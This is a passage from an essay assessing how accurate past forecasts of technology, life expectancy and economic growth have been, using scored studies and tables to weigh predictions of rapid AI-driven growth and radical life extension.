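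In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that life expectancy would exceed 100 by 2019. That year it was 79 in the United States and about 84 in Japan. He has since said that around 2030 the most diligent people will begin to gain more than a year of life expectancy each year. His forecasts about AI have been much more accurate. In 1999 he wrote that by 2029 machines would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person in conversation. A language model passed one version of the test in 2025.

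Dario Amodei's forecast of doubled lifespans belongs with these promises, though the 5 to 10 years he allows begin only when powerful AI arrives.

### Forecasts that were too low or about right

Experts have also underestimated progress, especially in life expectancy. In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin calculated that American life expectancy, then about 57, could never exceed 64.75 years. He lacked data for New Zealand, where women's life expectancy had already passed that figure in 1921. In 2002 Oeppen and Vaupel collected many such ceilings and found that life expectancy somewhere in the world exceeded them an average of five years after publication. For example, Olshansky and his colleagues wrote in 1990 that life expectancy at age 50 was unlikely to exceed another 35 years. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996.

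But Oeppen and Vaupel's own rule, that life expectancy for women in the leading country rises by three months a year, has since proved too optimistic. Japanese women's life expectancy rose from 85.2 years in 2002 to 87.1 in 2024, when the rule implied nearly 91. Bonnet and colleagues found that the highest life expectancy for women in any region of Western Europe rose by only 49 days a year between 1992 and 2019. Life expectancy did pass the limits once predicted for it, which is a good reason to distrust claims that progress must stop. But it passed them by rising a few months a year, so this record does not support the idea of a sudden doubling of lifespans.

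Forecasters have recently underestimated AI's progress in mathematics by a wide margin. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9 percent. Professional forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022, but a Google model reached 50.3 percent, a score they had not expected until about 2025. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from two companies reached that level in July 2025, and in 2026 AI proved theorems that had long been open.

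The best-known accurate forecast of living standards comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes. In 1930, at the start of the Depression, he predicted that people in the leading economies would be four to eight times as well off in a hundred years. Output per person is now about five times its 1930 level in Britain and seven to eight times in the United States. Keynes was right because he expected ordinary growth to resume and continue, and his range implies a rate of 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. His forecast of working hours was much less accurate. He thought people might work 15 hours a week, but most full-time workers still work more than twice that.

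### What happens when researchers score many forecasts

It is easy to pick individual forecasts that suit an argument, so several researchers have scored whole collections. Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976) compared Americans' predictions from those years with what happened. Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) tested 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by 2000 in a 1967 book. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti asked ten senior US Army scientists to judge predictions from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. They also cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues that examined when predicted technologies arrived. Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) is the broadest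 study, covering population, energy and the economy as well as technology.

| Study | Forecasts scored | What counts as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Technology and its effects, made 1890–1940 | Came true or was coming true | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 innovations, made 1967 for 2000 | Eight judges on average rate it as having happened | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technologies, more than ten years ahead | Happened close to the forecast date | 14% |
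| Mullins | 435 forecasts, ten or more years ahead | Happened close to the forecast date | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, made in the 1990s for 2020 | Works, is on sale or is in trial use anywhere | 76% (average score) |

The gap between 14 and 76 percent comes largely from differences in scoring. Fye and Mullins both allow a timing error of up to 30 percent of the forecast horizon, so a ten-year forecast can be three years early or late. Kott and Perconti give a forecast of a robot scout vehicle full credit if any advanced country has a tested prototype, regardless of when it appeared or how few armies use it. They chose that test because weapons adoption depends on wars and politics as well as technology. They also note that their score ignores important technologies that nobody predicted.

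Accuracy varies widely by field. Albright's judges rated about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications as correct, but no more than half in any other field. Among the military forecasts, those about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright suggests that computers were easier to forecast because their falling costs and rising power already followed steady trends in 1967. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) notes that one such trend, Moore's law, described progress in computer chips for nearly 50 years, while forecasts of world politics may be useful for only about five years.

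The economist John Kay reached a similar view of Kahn and Wiener's book in 1998. Someone in 1966 who expected materials, transport and medicines to keep improving at their recent pace would have predicted far more progress than happened, and would have predicted too little only in electronics. This pattern supports forecasts of what AI software will be able to do more than it supports forecasts about robots, factories and drugs, which matter at least as much for growth and mortality.

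Economic forecasts did worst in Mullins's data. They succeeded 18 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for technology forecasts and 41 percent for population forecasts. Mullins estimates that a random guess would succeed 21 percent of the time. The test is fairly generous to growth forecasts. A prediction of how large an economy will be after ten years of 10 percent growth counts as a success if the economy reaches that size in 7 to 13 years. Any steady growth rate between 7.6 and 14.6 percent would meet that standard.

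The methods may partly explain the poor result, since just over half of the economic forecasts came from scenarios, which did worse than average overall. Still, it would be rash to trust any growth forecast for 2050 to within a few percentage points, including the economists' 3.5 percent for rapid AI progress and the higher figures.

Extrapolating fast growth is especially risky. In a 2014 study of many countries, Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers found that periods of growth above 6 percent a year typically lasted about nine years. Growth then usually fell close to the world average of about 2 percent per person. Most of these periods occurred in poorer economies that were catching up, so the finding can't show how long an AI boom in a rich country would last. But the historical record gives little reason to expect that a few years of 10 percent growth would turn into 40.

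Experts have been surprisingly bad at forecasting technology. Wise found that specific expertise made no difference to accuracy and general technical expertise made very little. In Mullins's data, forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded 16 percent of the time and those based on numerical trends 48 percent. However, the expert forecasts all came from a single 1964 report, which may have been unusually poor. Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of their 100 forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. This record suggests that Demis Hassabis's far greater knowledge of AI and proteins makes him only slightly better than most people at predicting when disease will end.

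Mullins found that long-range forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. This does not support the common view that technology takes longer than forecasters expect, so there is no general reason to move every forecast date later.

### Which past forecasts to compare with

People remember spectacular failed forecasts better than dull successful ones, and some of the failed forecasts are partly invented. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and other researchers told a historian that the reporter had made up quotations. Muehlhauser also looked at a large collection of AI forecasts and found that about 70 percent came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists and people one interviewer had approached.

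A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a fairer picture of opinion at the time than the forecasts of Simon, Good and Minsky alone. Of those surveyed, 27 percent expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50. The last and largest group was right, since no computer had reached that level by 2022.

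Vague forecasts are a further problem because nobody can count them as failures. The programmer Dan Luu scored the predictions of well-known futurists and found that most of Alvin Toffler's were too vague to score. When Toffler was specific, he tended to predict that a trend would continue just before it stopped.

Even with a complete record, the estimated chance that a forecast will come true depends on which earlier forecasts are counted as similar. A sceptic might compare 10 percent growth with Strauss's forecast about electricity, Good's forecast of an intelligence explosion and the Long Boom. In all three, a new technology was expected to transform the economy, and none came true on time. Under a simple statistical rule, if n similar forecasts have failed and none has succeeded, the next has a 1 ÷ (n + 2) chance of coming true. Three failures give 20 percent. If the sceptic adds 15 more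 failures from old magazines, the chance falls to 5 percent without any new evidence about AI.

A person can reach almost any verdict on AI's likely effects by choosing which earlier forecasts to rely on. An optimist might choose forecasts of AI's performance, where experts have recently expected too little, and conclude that 10 percent annual growth is a cautious forecast. The choice also matters for mortality, because predicted limits to life expectancy have usually been too low, but promises of radical life extension by a set date have failed whenever that date has passed.

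A forecast of economic growth is best compared with other forecasts of growth, even if the technology behind it is new, and not with forecasts of a different kind of outcome, such as a high score on a mathematics test. This favours the sceptic only up to a point, because the technologies in the sceptic's list, like the American growth trend, are a poor guide to an economy in which machines do nearly everything. They are more informative about how long it takes to reach such an economy.

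### Capability, adoption and effect

Many of these forecasts went wrong after the technology itself had worked. Three cases show how far each one got:

| Technology | What it could do | How widely people used it | The promised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A full-scale American plant supplied electricity from 1957 | Supplies a little under a fifth of US electricity | Households still pay by the kilowatt-hour |
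| Computing and the internet | Intel built a chip with a billion transistors by 2006, four years before the Long Boom's date | More than half the world's people were online by 2020 | World growth of about 3 percent a year, half the 6 percent forecast |
| Genome sequencing | The cost of reading a genome fell from about $100 million to under $1,000 | Common for some cancers and rare diseases | Death rates fell no faster than before |

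A forecast about a technology can concern its capability (what it can do, such as prove a theorem), its adoption (how many people and firms will use it) or its effect (what that use will do to incomes, prices or death rates). Wise found that Americans predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than the technological changes themselves. We should expect this, because an effect usually requires both capability and adoption first. If each step had a 70 percent chance given the one before, the capability would be 70 percent likely, wide adoption 49 percent and the effect 34 percent.

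Whether economic growth reaches Jones's 10 percent a year depends on adoption and any remaining weak links, as well as on what AI can do. AI's success in mathematics is good evidence only about what AI can do.

Halving mortality requires even more steps, because a medical discovery must go through trials and regulatory review before it reaches ordinary patients. A doubled lifespan would take longer still to confirm. In 2004 de Grey told the BBC that the first person to live to 1,000 might already be 60. That person would now be about 82, so the forecast can't be confirmed for about another 900 years.
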